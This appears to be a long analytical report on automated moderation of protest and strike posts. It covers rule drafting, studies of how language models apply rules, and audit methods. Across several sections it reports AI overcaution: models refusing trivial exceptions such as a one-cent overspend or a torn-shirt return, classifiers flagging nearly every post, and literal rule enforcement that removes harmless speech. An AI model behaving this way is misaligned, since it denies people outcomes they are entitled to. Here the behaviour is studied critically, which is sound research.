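| ChatGPT | The comment, the name and the official rules | 0.68 |
| A trained classifier | Past removals in that subreddit | 0.81 |

On average, giving ChatGPT a subreddit's official rules as well as its name did not improve its score. Kim and colleagues give two explanations. Most violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT already recognizes, and moderators' real criteria often cannot be inferred from the stated rules. The rules did help in some subreddits. In one about fantasy football, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained classifier reached 0.82.

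The removals date from 2016 and 2017, and current models might use the rules better. The classifier's success also complicates the argument of Neumann and colleagues, since the moderators' past decisions evidently contained much of what the rules left out. A community could include some of those decisions in its prompt as examples, though it would have to remove the mistaken ones first.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators, because a model cannot take responsibility for a removal. But the company that deploys the model can take responsibility by hearing appeals and correcting errors, so their argument supports a right to appeal to a person more clearly than it supports having a person make every decision.

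### One rule, written twice

A hypothetical platform has the rule "Do not organize people to confront a person." The platform wants to prevent organized groups from injuring people or frightening them at home, but has not written that down. Four invented posts test the rule.

| Post | Decision under the short rule | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Picket at the factory gate, Monday, 5 a.m. Stop every driver and ask them to turn back." | Remove | The picketers would confront drivers |
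| "March to the plant manager's house, Saturday, 7 p.m. Bring drums." | Remove | The marchers would confront the manager |
| "Nobody works on Monday. We will shut them down." | Unclear | "Them" could mean the company or its managers |
| "Meet in the north car park at 6 on Monday. Bring bats and knives." | Leave up | The post mentions nobody to confront |

Removing the picket notice is literal enforcement, because asking a driver to turn back injures nobody. The call to bring weapons is the most dangerous of the four, but the rule's wording doesn't cover it. On a real platform, a separate rule against violence would probably cover it, but a model given only this rule should leave it up.

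A fuller version keeps the original sentence and adds the missing parts:

- Purpose: to prevent organized groups from injuring people or frightening them at home.
- Rule: do not organize people to confront a person.
- Definitions: "organize" means to give others a time, a place or an instruction to act on. "Confront" means to challenge somebody face to face. A "home" includes the street outside it.
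- Also covered: calls to bring weapons to any gathering, even if the post names no target, and calls to gather at a person's home.
- Exempt: pickets, strikes, marches and boycotts at workplaces and in public places, including calls to argue with people there. Figures of speech about stopping an organization's business are exempt too.
- Order: the clauses on weapons and homes override the exemptions, and the exemptions override the general rule.
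- Doubtful cases: if it is unclear whether an exemption applies, ask whether following the post's instructions would put anyone at risk of injury or bring a crowd to their home. Remove the post if it clearly would, leave it up if it clearly would not, and otherwise send it to a person.
- Examples: "Boycott the bakery until Ortiz rehires Sam": leave up. "Everyone to Ortiz's flat at midnight": remove.
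- Output: the decision, the part of the rule applied and the words in the post that settled it.

If the model follows this text, three of the four decisions change.

| Post | Short rule | Full rule | Part that decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picket at the gate | Remove | Leave up | Exemption for pickets |
| March to the manager's house | Remove | Remove | Clause on homes |
| "We will shut them down" | Unclear | Leave up | Exemption for figures of speech |
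| Bats and knives | Leave up | Remove | Clause on weapons |

The platform removes the march either way, but now for a reason the union can dispute. If the platform's only purpose had been to prevent injury, removing a peaceful march with drums would have been literal enforcement. By also aiming to prevent fear at home, the platform has taken the manager's side on a question about which people reasonably disagree, and careful drafting cannot avoid that choice.

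The platform's policy staff widened the written rule by adding the weapons clause, so the moderator did not have to stretch the old wording to cover a dangerous post.

None of the four decisions depended on the test for doubtful cases. The test is meant for posts that nobody foresaw, and it will not catch all of them. For example, marching to a prime minister's official residence is a very ordinary kind of protest, but the new rule would remove notices of such a march because the prime minister lives there and the clause on homes overrides the exemption for marches. The platform can exempt official residences once it sees the problem, but it may have removed some notices by then.

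### What the longer rule costs

People the platform did not anticipate can use the exemption for pickets. Suppose a group hostile to Muslims posts "Peaceful picket outside the Ash Street mosque, Friday, 1 p.m. Let them see how many of us there are." The post describes a picket in a public place and mentions no weapons or homes, so the full rule allows it. The short rule would have prohibited it because the group plainly means to confront worshippers.

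The platform could withdraw the exemption whenever a crowd gathers at a place of worship, but that would also remove a protest by people abused by a priest, outside the church where he abused them. It could instead consider who is organizing the picket and how they have behaved before. A group's record is useful evidence of danger, but using it would again invite governments and employers to lobby against particular unions.

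In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000 calls to picket, of which 980 are harmless and 20 are meant to frighten people. The short rule removes all 1,000. The full rule leaves them all up if none mentions weapons or a home. Sending every call to picket near a place of worship to a reviewer might catch most of the 20, but also delay some of the 980 until after the picket.

The test for doubtful cases also leaves the model more discretion. Words such as "risk" and "clearly" have no fixed threshold, and a model might see more risk in a crowd of strikers than in an equally angry crowd of football fans. Two phrasings of the test could produce different decisions, as Palla and colleagues found with playlist requests. If the model had to quote the words that settled each decision, auditors could look for such patterns, though its stated reasons may not be its real ones.

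Length is also a practical problem. According to the tutorial, gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable answers at 10,000 tokens, but 50 rules of about 400 tokens each would take up 20,000. The platform would have to divide the rules among several prompts, and an exemption in one prompt would not protect a post from a rule in another. The notice that promises to choke the depot could be allowed under the rule on confrontation, which exempts figures of speech, and still be removed under the list of verbs.

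## Whether language models read a rule for its purpose

Even with a carefully written prompt, a model will receive posts that the policy staff did not foresee, such as a notice of a march to a prime minister's official residence. The third premise of the argument about organizers is that automated moderators do not correct for over-inclusive rules in such cases. This is plainly true of matching banks and lists of forbidden words, which contain no information about a rule's purpose. A language model can at least process a written statement of that purpose, and experiments can measure whether including one changes its decisions.

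To leave the strike notice up under the rule against threatening verbs, a model has to recognize that "choke" is a figure of speech and treat that as a reason not to remove the notice, even though the verb is on the list. A model that could only recognize the figure of speech would misclassify fewer posts but still enforce the rule literally. Studies of moderation mostly test how well models understand posts. The best evidence on how models apply rules comes from experiments about restaurant signs, shop policies and court cases.

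### Better than a word filter

Optimists argue that language models handle satire, quotation and context better than older tools because they process whole passages and have learned from a wide range of text. Some of the evidence comes from Reddit. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues in which models given a subreddit's rules detected violations with high accuracy. The paper's own data show how much room for improvement the older tools left.

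One study covered 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments in 24 mostly political or controversial subreddits, all made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About one decision in seven was part of a dispute, where moderators took conflicting actions on the same item. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person last, and usually the person restored something the bot had removed. One filter, meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". Another removed a comment whose writer admitted to "scrolling comments like an idiot".

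Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models the name, description and rules of each subreddit, and asked them whether to approve or remove 24,000 of the items. They scored the answers against the moderators' final decisions using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed decisions by human moderators, 0.59 where a person had followed a bot, and 0.51 where people had contradicted each other.

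The models could therefore correct some of the word filters' mistakes, but they performed close to chance on comments that divided human moderators. These scores measure agreement with moderators, who may themselves enforce rules literally. For example, the moderators rarely challenged removals like that of the "idiot" comment, so a model could be marked wrong for approving it.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

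A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. A rule against slurs covers these uses, although removing them does not protect the group. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether automated systems could tell these uses apart from attacks.

The study used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to that community. By majority vote, they judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses and the rest to be derogatory.

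Chance and Chang ran the posts through four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). They added Perspective API, an older classifier from Jigsaw, for comparison.

One of their measures was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by luck. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the rate expected by chance, then

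κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Suppose people call 59 of 100 posts reclaimed and a model calls 50 of the same 100 reclaimed. If the model were choosing at random, it would agree with people on about 50 posts (0.59 × 0.50 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.50). If they actually agree on 60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.2. Perfect agreement would give 1, and a negative value means the model did worse than chance.

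Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the best, Llama 3, scored only 0.04. Posts by Black users would therefore be especially at risk if a platform relied on these systems.

The other main measure was F1, calculated here with reclaimed use, not rule-breaking, as the category to find. In terms of precision *P* and recall *R*,

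F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful, so its recall and F1 for reclaimed posts were both zero. It was an odd choice for this task, since the Allen Institute for AI built it mainly to check requests to chatbots.

When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model mostly became less likely to flag anything. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Flagging less helped raise ShieldGemma's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, because most of the posts were harmless. A system that flagged nothing would have scored higher, with a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.74.

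### What the systems got wrong

Despite the title *Policy Over Purpose*, in many of these mistakes the model misapplied its policy rather than enforcing it literally. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race. A reclaimed slur doesn't do that, so flagging one is a misclassification. ShieldGemma's policy is closer to an over-inclusive rule because it explicitly prohibits racial slurs, although it also permits positive references to a protected group.

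Missing context also explains some of the disagreement. The people who labelled the posts assumed that each author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to assume this. A second prompt added that instruction and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. With it, GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 moved closer to the human labels, while Llama 3 and WildChat moved further away.

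The audit also tested the claim about satire and quotation directly. Five of the systems classified each post's use of the slur into one of eight categories, which included sarcasm, quotation and counter-speech. Random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time.

| System | Accuracy with the basic prompt | Accuracy with definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
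| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3 | 23% | 30% |
| WildChat | 28% | 5% |

Most systems did much better than chance but were still wrong on most posts. The categories are also hard for people, and the human labels record a majority view.

Adding definitions to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the new prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became common in the explanations and replaced more specific observations about emoji, hashtags or affectionate tone. "Reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. A union reading such an explanation could easily conclude that the model had checked whether an exemption applied, when it had only repeated the exemption's wording.

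Perspective API scored near the bottom, which partly supports the hopeful view. The audited models also date from 2024 or earlier and are older than those platforms now deploy. Slurs are also only a proxy for organizing speech. A moderator often has to know who is speaking to interpret a slur, whereas most of the evidence for what "choke this depot until they bargain" means is in the phrase itself.

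### Guide dogs and squawking parrots

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, separated a rule's words from its purpose much more cleanly. They wrote short stories about rules, including Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, and gave the reason for each rule. In one story, a restaurant forbids dogs so that noisy pets don't disturb customers. A customer then arrives with a noisy dog, a well-behaved service dog, a squawking parrot or a friend. The service dog violates only the rule's wording, while the parrot violates only its purpose.

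In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the customer had broken the rule. To rule out memorized answers, half the tests used stories written after the models were trained. In these new stories, breaking the words of the rule raised the models' ratings by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and defeating its purpose raised them by 2.4 to 3.2 points, so these models did not apply the wording alone.

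A second experiment used smaller, cheaper models that companies are more likely to deploy at scale: GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. A rule's purpose still affected their ratings under every version of the instructions, but its wording always had a larger effect. Their average ratings also correlated strongly with people's (median about 0.91).

That correlation is limited evidence that the models consider a rule's purpose, because a model that followed only the wording could also correlate highly with people's ratings. Suppose people's average ratings for the noisy dog, the service dog, the parrot and the friend are 7, 5, 3 and 1. A strictly literal model would answer 7, 7, 1 and 1, and its ratings would still have a correlation of 0.89 with people's. The models' ratings also changed with the purpose when the wording stayed the same, which is better evidence.

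People in these studies also gave a rule's wording more weight than its purpose when they had time to think, so a model that copied them perfectly would sometimes enforce rules literally.

Another experiment required a yes or no answer, which is closer to a moderation decision. It included a reminder that the participant had only four seconds to answer, or had to reflect for 15. The reminder did not change the models' processing time, since they produced a single token either way. It affected the answers of two models, but not those of GPT-4o or Llama 3.2.

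| Model and type of case | "Broke the rule", with the 4-second reminder | "Broke the rule", with the 15-second reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, only the words broken | 54% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus, only the words broken | 89% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, only the purpose defeated | 46% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus, only the purpose defeated | 18% | 24% |

Cases like the service dog test for literal enforcement. Claude 3 Opus found a violation in nearly all of them, even though the reason for the rule was available to it. Gemini found no violation in many more of them, but it also found violations in almost half the cases that the rule's words did not cover. A moderator with that tendency would remove more of the posts a union had carefully written to comply with the rules.

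*Speaking of Language* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models' legal interpretation. The leading models partly matched human judgements about what words in a rule mean, and the framing of the question affected them less than it did smaller models. However, they sometimes gave an implausible answer when they had to choose yes or no.

### A torn shirt and a cent too much for flour

Finding that somebody has broken a rule is different from deciding what to do about it. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tested how language models and people make that decision, using ten everyday scenarios, each in six versions of varying severity. In one version, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. About 73% of the people who saw this version would have accepted the return. OpenAI's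 o1 refused, explaining that the shirt was not in its original condition.

The researchers compared 303 people in the United States with 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models refused exceptions significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions. Google's models were the most flexible, but they still refused significantly more often than people did in 48 of the 60.

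People also distinguished large departures from small ones. Most rejected a delivery 15 miles outside a company's delivery area, but about 60% approved one a hundredth of a mile outside it. The models usually refused both. When a friend had set a $10 limit on flour for a birthday cake, 92% of people would have paid $10.01. GPT-4o refused even after the researchers instructed it to reason as a consequentialist, judging actions by their outcomes. Its stated reason was that spending the extra cent might upset the friend.

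Some of these exceptions have little to do with a rule's purpose. A driver who runs a red light to help somebody who has fainted, as 83% of people would, sets the rule aside for a more important goal. The torn shirt case is more like the strike notice, because a returns policy presumably exists to stop customers from damaging goods and then asking for a refund. That reason isn't in the scenario, so the model had to infer it.

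Differences in how the models were tested may explain why GPT-4o gave weight to purpose in the restaurant stories but insisted on the letter of shop policies. Nunes and colleagues supplied the rule's purpose and asked whether somebody had broken the rule. DiSorbo and colleagues supplied a policy, told the model to respond as an employee or friend, and asked it to act. A moderation prompt that contains only a rule and a post is more like the shop test. If so, adding the rule's purpose could noticeably change a moderator's decisions, but confirming this would require testing the same cases with and without it.

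### Models in the judge's seat

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case, varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved much like the model. Changing the prompt did not make GPT-4o decide like a judge.

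The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a further experiment. In a complicated dispute about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, but the models applied the governing rules consistently and correctly. Posner attributed the models' formalism to their training on the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges publish, which leaves out much of what influences their decisions.

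These experiments show that models resist the influence of a defendant's sympathetic qualities, but they do not establish that models would ignore a rule's purpose. Those qualities have little to do with the purpose, since a sympathetic defendant may still be guilty.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to testing whether language models read a rule for its purpose. Its six experiments, which produced about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. Asking a model to predict what a judge would decide made it somewhat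 less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

For a platform, this suggests that a model's main instruction could matter more than details later in the prompt. "Apply this rule" may produce literal enforcement, while "remove whatever is harmful" may lead the model to disregard the rule and its exemptions. Schauer's middle position, in which a rule's wording normally prevails but strong reasons can override it, requires the kind of balancing that these models did badly. But justice is much broader than the purpose of one rule, so a narrow instruction to check for a risk of physical harm might work better.

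A model's answer can also hide a dispute about what a rule means. In one insurance case, a federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that such a question assumes one correct answer, and that the reply can present a choice between values as a fact about language. A model could similarly label a photograph of an ICE officer in a marked vest as fitting Meta's clause on outing undercover officers, without indicating that people disagree about whom the clause protects.

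### What models learn from labels

Training data may make models harsher than the people who label it. In an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2023, Balagopalan and colleagues had one group record facts about each item, such as whether it had a feature that a rule prohibited, and had another group read the rule and judge whether the same item broke it. The second group found fewer violations than the factual labels implied, and models trained on the factual labels were harsher than models trained on the judgements.

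The depot notice shows how this could happen on a platform. If the company asks reviewers whether a post says that somebody will choke a target, they will truthfully answer yes. If it shows them the whole rule and asks whether the notice breaks it, some will say no, because they hesitate to condemn an obvious figure of speech. If the company trains a model on the first set of answers, the training data won't include that hesitation. The experiment concerned trained models, so its results apply most directly to classifiers, but they could also apply to language models trained on reviewers' labels, as some of Meta's are.

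Better training data can reduce rigidity. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two models on people's answers to the everyday scenarios. They then measured the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' refusal rates and people's.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
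| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o improved most when trained on explanations, although it had only 50 per scenario, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. Gemini did slightly better with the yes-or-no answers. Both models became more flexible even in scenarios they had not trained on, so a platform might not need examples of every slogan. By comparison, asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step narrowed its gap only from 45.3 points to 40.6.

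Training a model to imitate people's exceptions may also teach it their political preferences, which the shirt and flour scenarios could not reveal.

### Newer models and untested posts

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The most recent evidence is a test of reasoning effort that Nunes and colleagues added to their work in August 2026. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. For most models, raising it made no detectable difference to how they applied rules, but Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-oss gave more weight to a rule's purpose at higher settings. The GPT-oss result is especially relevant to moderation because gpt-oss-safeguard is based on those models, though OpenAI's further training could have changed this behaviour.

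Newer models can also be more permissive without being better at interpreting rules. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce encyclopedia text about 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. But GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion the following month. Neither change was announced. They tested what models will write, so the results reveal little about how models would judge a user's post, but they do suggest that a platform's own test results can go out of date even if the platform changes nothing.

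The number of rules in a prompt also affects how models apply them. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports a test with the 57 rules of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Models found a given rule violated less often when the prompt included all the rules than when it included only that one. A platform that splits a long policy into separate prompts may therefore get more removals, even if it keeps every exemption. Those extra removals may or may not be mistakes.

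None of these studies tested Muse Spark, the model Meta told its staff to use, or checked whether stating a rule's purpose changes a model's decisions on strike and protest notices. Meta's comparison of language models with its reviewers does not provide this evidence either, because it may count literal removals as correct.

The third premise is therefore only partly true of language models. They can take a rule's purpose into account when the prompt states it, but they often follow the wording when given only the policy. In the yes-or-no test, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus found no violation in 2% to 46% of the cases that broke a rule's wording but not its purpose, depending on the model and the reminder. If models treated strike notices the same way, an organizer's chance of keeping a harmless notice online would depend heavily on which model the platform used.

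## How to check enforcement against a rule's purpose

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss literal enforcement, so a platform also has to check whether each removal helped prevent the harm the rule targets. An auditor can do this in six main ways.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close review of one case | The cause of a removal, including hidden guidance | How often the same thing happens |
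| Paired test posts | Whether a moderator responds to wording or to purpose | How common such posts are on the platform |
| Blind samples judged twice | The rate of literal enforcement | Rare mistakes and outside pressure |
| Appeal reversal rates | Mistakes that users contest | Removals that nobody appeals, and errors that the appeal repeats |
| Error rates by group | Unequal effects on organizers | The reason for the difference |
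| Trial runs | Failures before the day of a protest | Slogans and tools that nobody has used yet |

### Reviewing one case closely

The Oversight Board checks a removal against Meta's rules, then the company's stated values, and then a human-rights test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant is a UN treaty written for governments, but Meta has said it will respect human rights under the UN's voluntary principles for businesses.

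The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) goes through all of these steps. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page that the Taliban had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. A user clicked "report post" but never finished the complaint. The click still triggered a classifier, which sent the post to a human reviewer. The reviewer removed it as praise of a terrorist organization, and a second reviewer agreed.

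| Part of the test | What it requires | The Board's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legality | A rule clear and accessible enough for users to follow and moderators to apply | Serious concerns, because Meta defined "praise" too broadly and did not explain how it fitted with the exception for news reporting |
| Legitimate aim | An acceptable purpose | Met, because the rule protects people's lives and safety |
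| Necessity and proportionality | A removal that can prevent the harm, in the least intrusive way, at a reasonable cost to expression | Not met, because the post only reported an announcement |

The necessity test comes closest to a test for literal enforcement, but it is stricter. A removal that serves the rule's purpose by slightly reducing a real danger can still fail if a warning label would have worked as well. The legality test exposes hidden guidance, such as an internal instruction to treat as praise anything that "makes people think more positively about" a banned group. The public rule allowed news reporting, so removing a news report under that instruction was a misclassification, though the Board understood why reviewers had made it.

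Auditors should also question the purpose a platform gives for its rule. In the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook's software had removed a Brazilian health post from Instagram because it showed nipples. Facebook argued that its nudity rule helped prevent the sharing of child abuse images and of intimate pictures without consent. The Board pointed out that separate rules already prohibited both. A harm that another rule already prevents is a weak reason for removing a post under this one.

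Even a close review may not explain why a mistake happened. Meta could not tell the Board why two reviewers had overlooked the exception for reporting, because moderators record which rule they applied but not why. Meta also only partly answered the Board's questions about how accurately reviewers enforced the ban on praise and how many removals Meta later reversed.

### Paired test posts

Auditors can test a moderator by writing pairs of posts with similar wording but different purposes. In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a collection of such posts for testing hate speech detectors. It contains both hateful sentences and harmless ones that share much of their vocabulary, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

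For the rule against saying that you will beat, burn, choke or kill a target, one pair might be "We'll beat them in Monday's ballot" and "We'll beat them in Monday's car park crowd." Both must fit the rule's wording; otherwise a moderator could tell them apart without considering the rule's purpose. An auditor might send a model 200 such pairs.

| Decision | Pairs | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
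| Removes only the threat | 76 | The model distinguishes the two |
| Removes both | 90 | Literal enforcement, or failure to recognize a figure of speech |
| Leaves both up | 30 | The model is too lenient |
| Removes only the harmless post | 4 | The model is confused |

The model judges 272 of the 400 posts correctly, or 68%, but removes 94 of the 200 harmless ones. To find out why, the auditor can ask it separately whether the writer of each harmless post means to hurt anybody. If the model answers no and still removes the post, it is enforcing the rule literally. The auditor can then add the rule's purpose to the prompt and run the pairs again. This would take little effort and would fill a gap in the research on language models.

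A third post in each set can test for loopholes by making the same threat without any of the listed verbs. Without this test, a platform might rate a model highly for leaving up figures of speech when the model fails to flag any threat that is hard to interpret.

Because the auditor writes the posts, the results can't show how many real notices a platform removes. A model may also have seen published test sentences in training. Testing the model alone will miss mistakes elsewhere, such as a classifier deleting a post before the model receives it, so it is better to post the tests from trial accounts in a closed copy of the platform. The same setup can test behaviour triggers, with one trial account looking up marches and another copying profiles at the same speed.

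### Judging real posts twice

To measure how often literal enforcement happens, auditors need a random sample of real decisions. The procedure is simple, though the order matters:

1. The platform writes down the rule's purpose before anybody sees the sample.
2. Auditors draw removed posts at random and mix in posts that the platform left up, so that nobody can guess the original decision.
3. One panel receives the full rule, including internal lists and exceptions, and decides whether each post fits it.
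4. Another panel receives the purpose but not the rule, and decides whether removing each post would help to prevent the harm.

Both panels should see the whole thread and every image, or they will repeat mistakes caused by missing context. The panels should be separate because someone who has just decided that a post breaks a rule may be more likely to see it as dangerous. Comparing their answers on the removed posts shows which removals were literal enforcement and which were misclassification.

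The Oversight Board recommended part of this procedure in the breast cancer case. It asked Facebook to continuously audit a statistically representative sample of automated removals, to reverse mistakes and learn from them. Such an audit would have caught the mistaken removal of the health post, which an exception plainly covered, but it would probably miss removals that follow a rule's wording but not its purpose.

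### A worked audit

Suppose auditors draw 300 removals from a week of national protests and 300 from an ordinary week, with these invented results:

| | Protest week | Ordinary week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removals in the sample | 300 | 300 |
| Removals against the rule's purpose | 30 | 9 |
| Rate | 10% | 3% |
| Of these, posts that fit the rule's words | 18 | 6 |

The difference between the rates is 7 percentage points. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. For two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> from samples of size *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>, it is

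√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub>].

The standard error of the difference is √[(0.10 × 0.90)/300 + (0.03 × 0.97)/300], or about 0.020. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the 7-point difference gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1 to 10.9 percentage points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of audits. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. With 100 removals from each week and the same rates, the interval would run from barely above zero to nearly 14 points.

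The protest-week rate is 3.3 times the ordinary rate, but that ratio is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.9.

The panel that judged wording found that 18 of the 30 protest-week removals fitted the rule, and the other 12 were misclassifications. In the ordinary week, 6 removals fitted the rule. The rate of literal enforcement was therefore 6% in the protest week and 2% in the ordinary week, a difference of 4 percentage points (confidence interval about 0.9 to 7.1).

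The judges will also make mistakes. If they wrongly object to 2% of the removals that did serve the purpose, each sample contains about six mistaken objections. Correcting for these errors would lower the counts to about 24 and 3. The difference would still be about 7 points, but the ratio would rise from 3.3 to about 8, which is a good reason to publish the difference first.

The formula also assumes that each removal is a separate decision. If 25 of the 30 were copies of one cartoon in a matching bank, the platform would have made one bad decision and repeated it, and the interval would be far too narrow. Auditors should group copies before calculating anything.

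Even a careful comparison of weeks would not show whether organizers account for the increase, because people may post more angry jokes of every kind during a protest. To find out, the panels would have to mark which sampled posts were calls to protest or strike and compare those with the rest.

### Why auditors need the posts that stayed up

A platform can avoid all removals that conflict with a rule's purpose by removing nothing. An audit that checks only removals would give that platform a perfect score, however many threats it left online.

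Suppose the platform removed 20,000 posts in the protest week and left up a million, and auditors also sample 2,000 of those it left up. They find 6 that the platform should have removed to prevent harm, and 40 that broke the rule as worded but were harmless. Scaled up to the full million, that is about 3,000 harmful posts still online and about 20,000 harmless posts that moderators left up despite the rule's wording.

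Literal enforcement accounted for about 1,200 removals (6% of 20,000). Moderators spared about 94% of the harmless posts that fitted the rule (20,000 out of 21,200). This share is *c* in the earlier formula for organizers' losses, and calculating it requires data on spared posts as well as removals. A platform with the same 1,200 bad removals but only 1,200 spared harmless posts would have a *c* of 50%, meaning that its moderator applied the rule much more literally.

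The estimate of 3,000 harmful posts is rough because it depends on only six examples. The true number could easily be from about 1,100 to 6,500. Auditors can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily among posts that a classifier scored just below the threshold for removal, then giving each of those posts less weight in the total. They still need to sample some posts with very low scores, since a threat that uses none of the usual words may score that low.

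### Who should judge a disputed purpose

For most strike notices, judges who know the language will probably agree that a figure of speech endangers nobody, but they will agree much less about a photograph of an immigration officer in a marked vest. Averaging their votes would hide their disagreement about what the rule is for.

The platform should choose and publish the rule's purpose, because it is responsible for the rule. Its staff should not be the only people who apply that purpose, since they have an interest in finding few errors and organizers have an interest in finding many. A reasonable panel would include people who speak the language and know the movement, people who have experienced the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and people with no stake in either side. Government officials could give evidence about danger, but giving them a vote would let a government help decide which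 protests against it stay online.

If the published purpose supports several readings, auditors can report a result for each. Suppose 22 of the 30 protest-week removals serve no purpose on any reading, while the other 8 protect officers only if the rule covers any officer who might be attacked. The rate is 7.3% on the wide reading and 10% on the narrow one. Reporting both shows readers how much of the result depends on the dispute and gives the platform some reason to settle it. Outsiders can also use the Board's legitimate-aim test to reject a purpose, such as sparing a government embarrassment, however clearly the platform has stated it.

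### Appeals and comparisons between groups

Appeal reversal rates take almost no effort to collect, and in the breast cancer case the Oversight Board asked Facebook to publish them for automated removals under each rule. But they are a poor measure of literal enforcement. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 notices, 600 that fit the rule's words and 400 that do not, and 30% of the users in each group appeal. If the reviewers apply the same words, they will restore the 120 misclassified notices and uphold the other 180 removals. The platform will report a reversal rate of 40%, but the reversals will include none of the notices it wrongly removed by applying the rule literally.

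A falling reversal rate could also mean either that the platform is making fewer mistakes or that it is reviewing appeals more strictly. Letting users explain their appeals would help auditors too, because the platform would have a record of what it misunderstood. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) recommends allowing such explanations for satire, awareness-raising and condemnation.

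Comparing error rates between groups can reveal a disparity that an average hides. The same paper asks companies to evaluate automated systems continually on the users most at risk, rather than judge them by tests wholly or mostly in English. A 2025 joint declaration by free-expression rapporteurs from the UN and three regional bodies, which EFF quotes, warns that biased datasets and opaque training can amplify existing inequalities.

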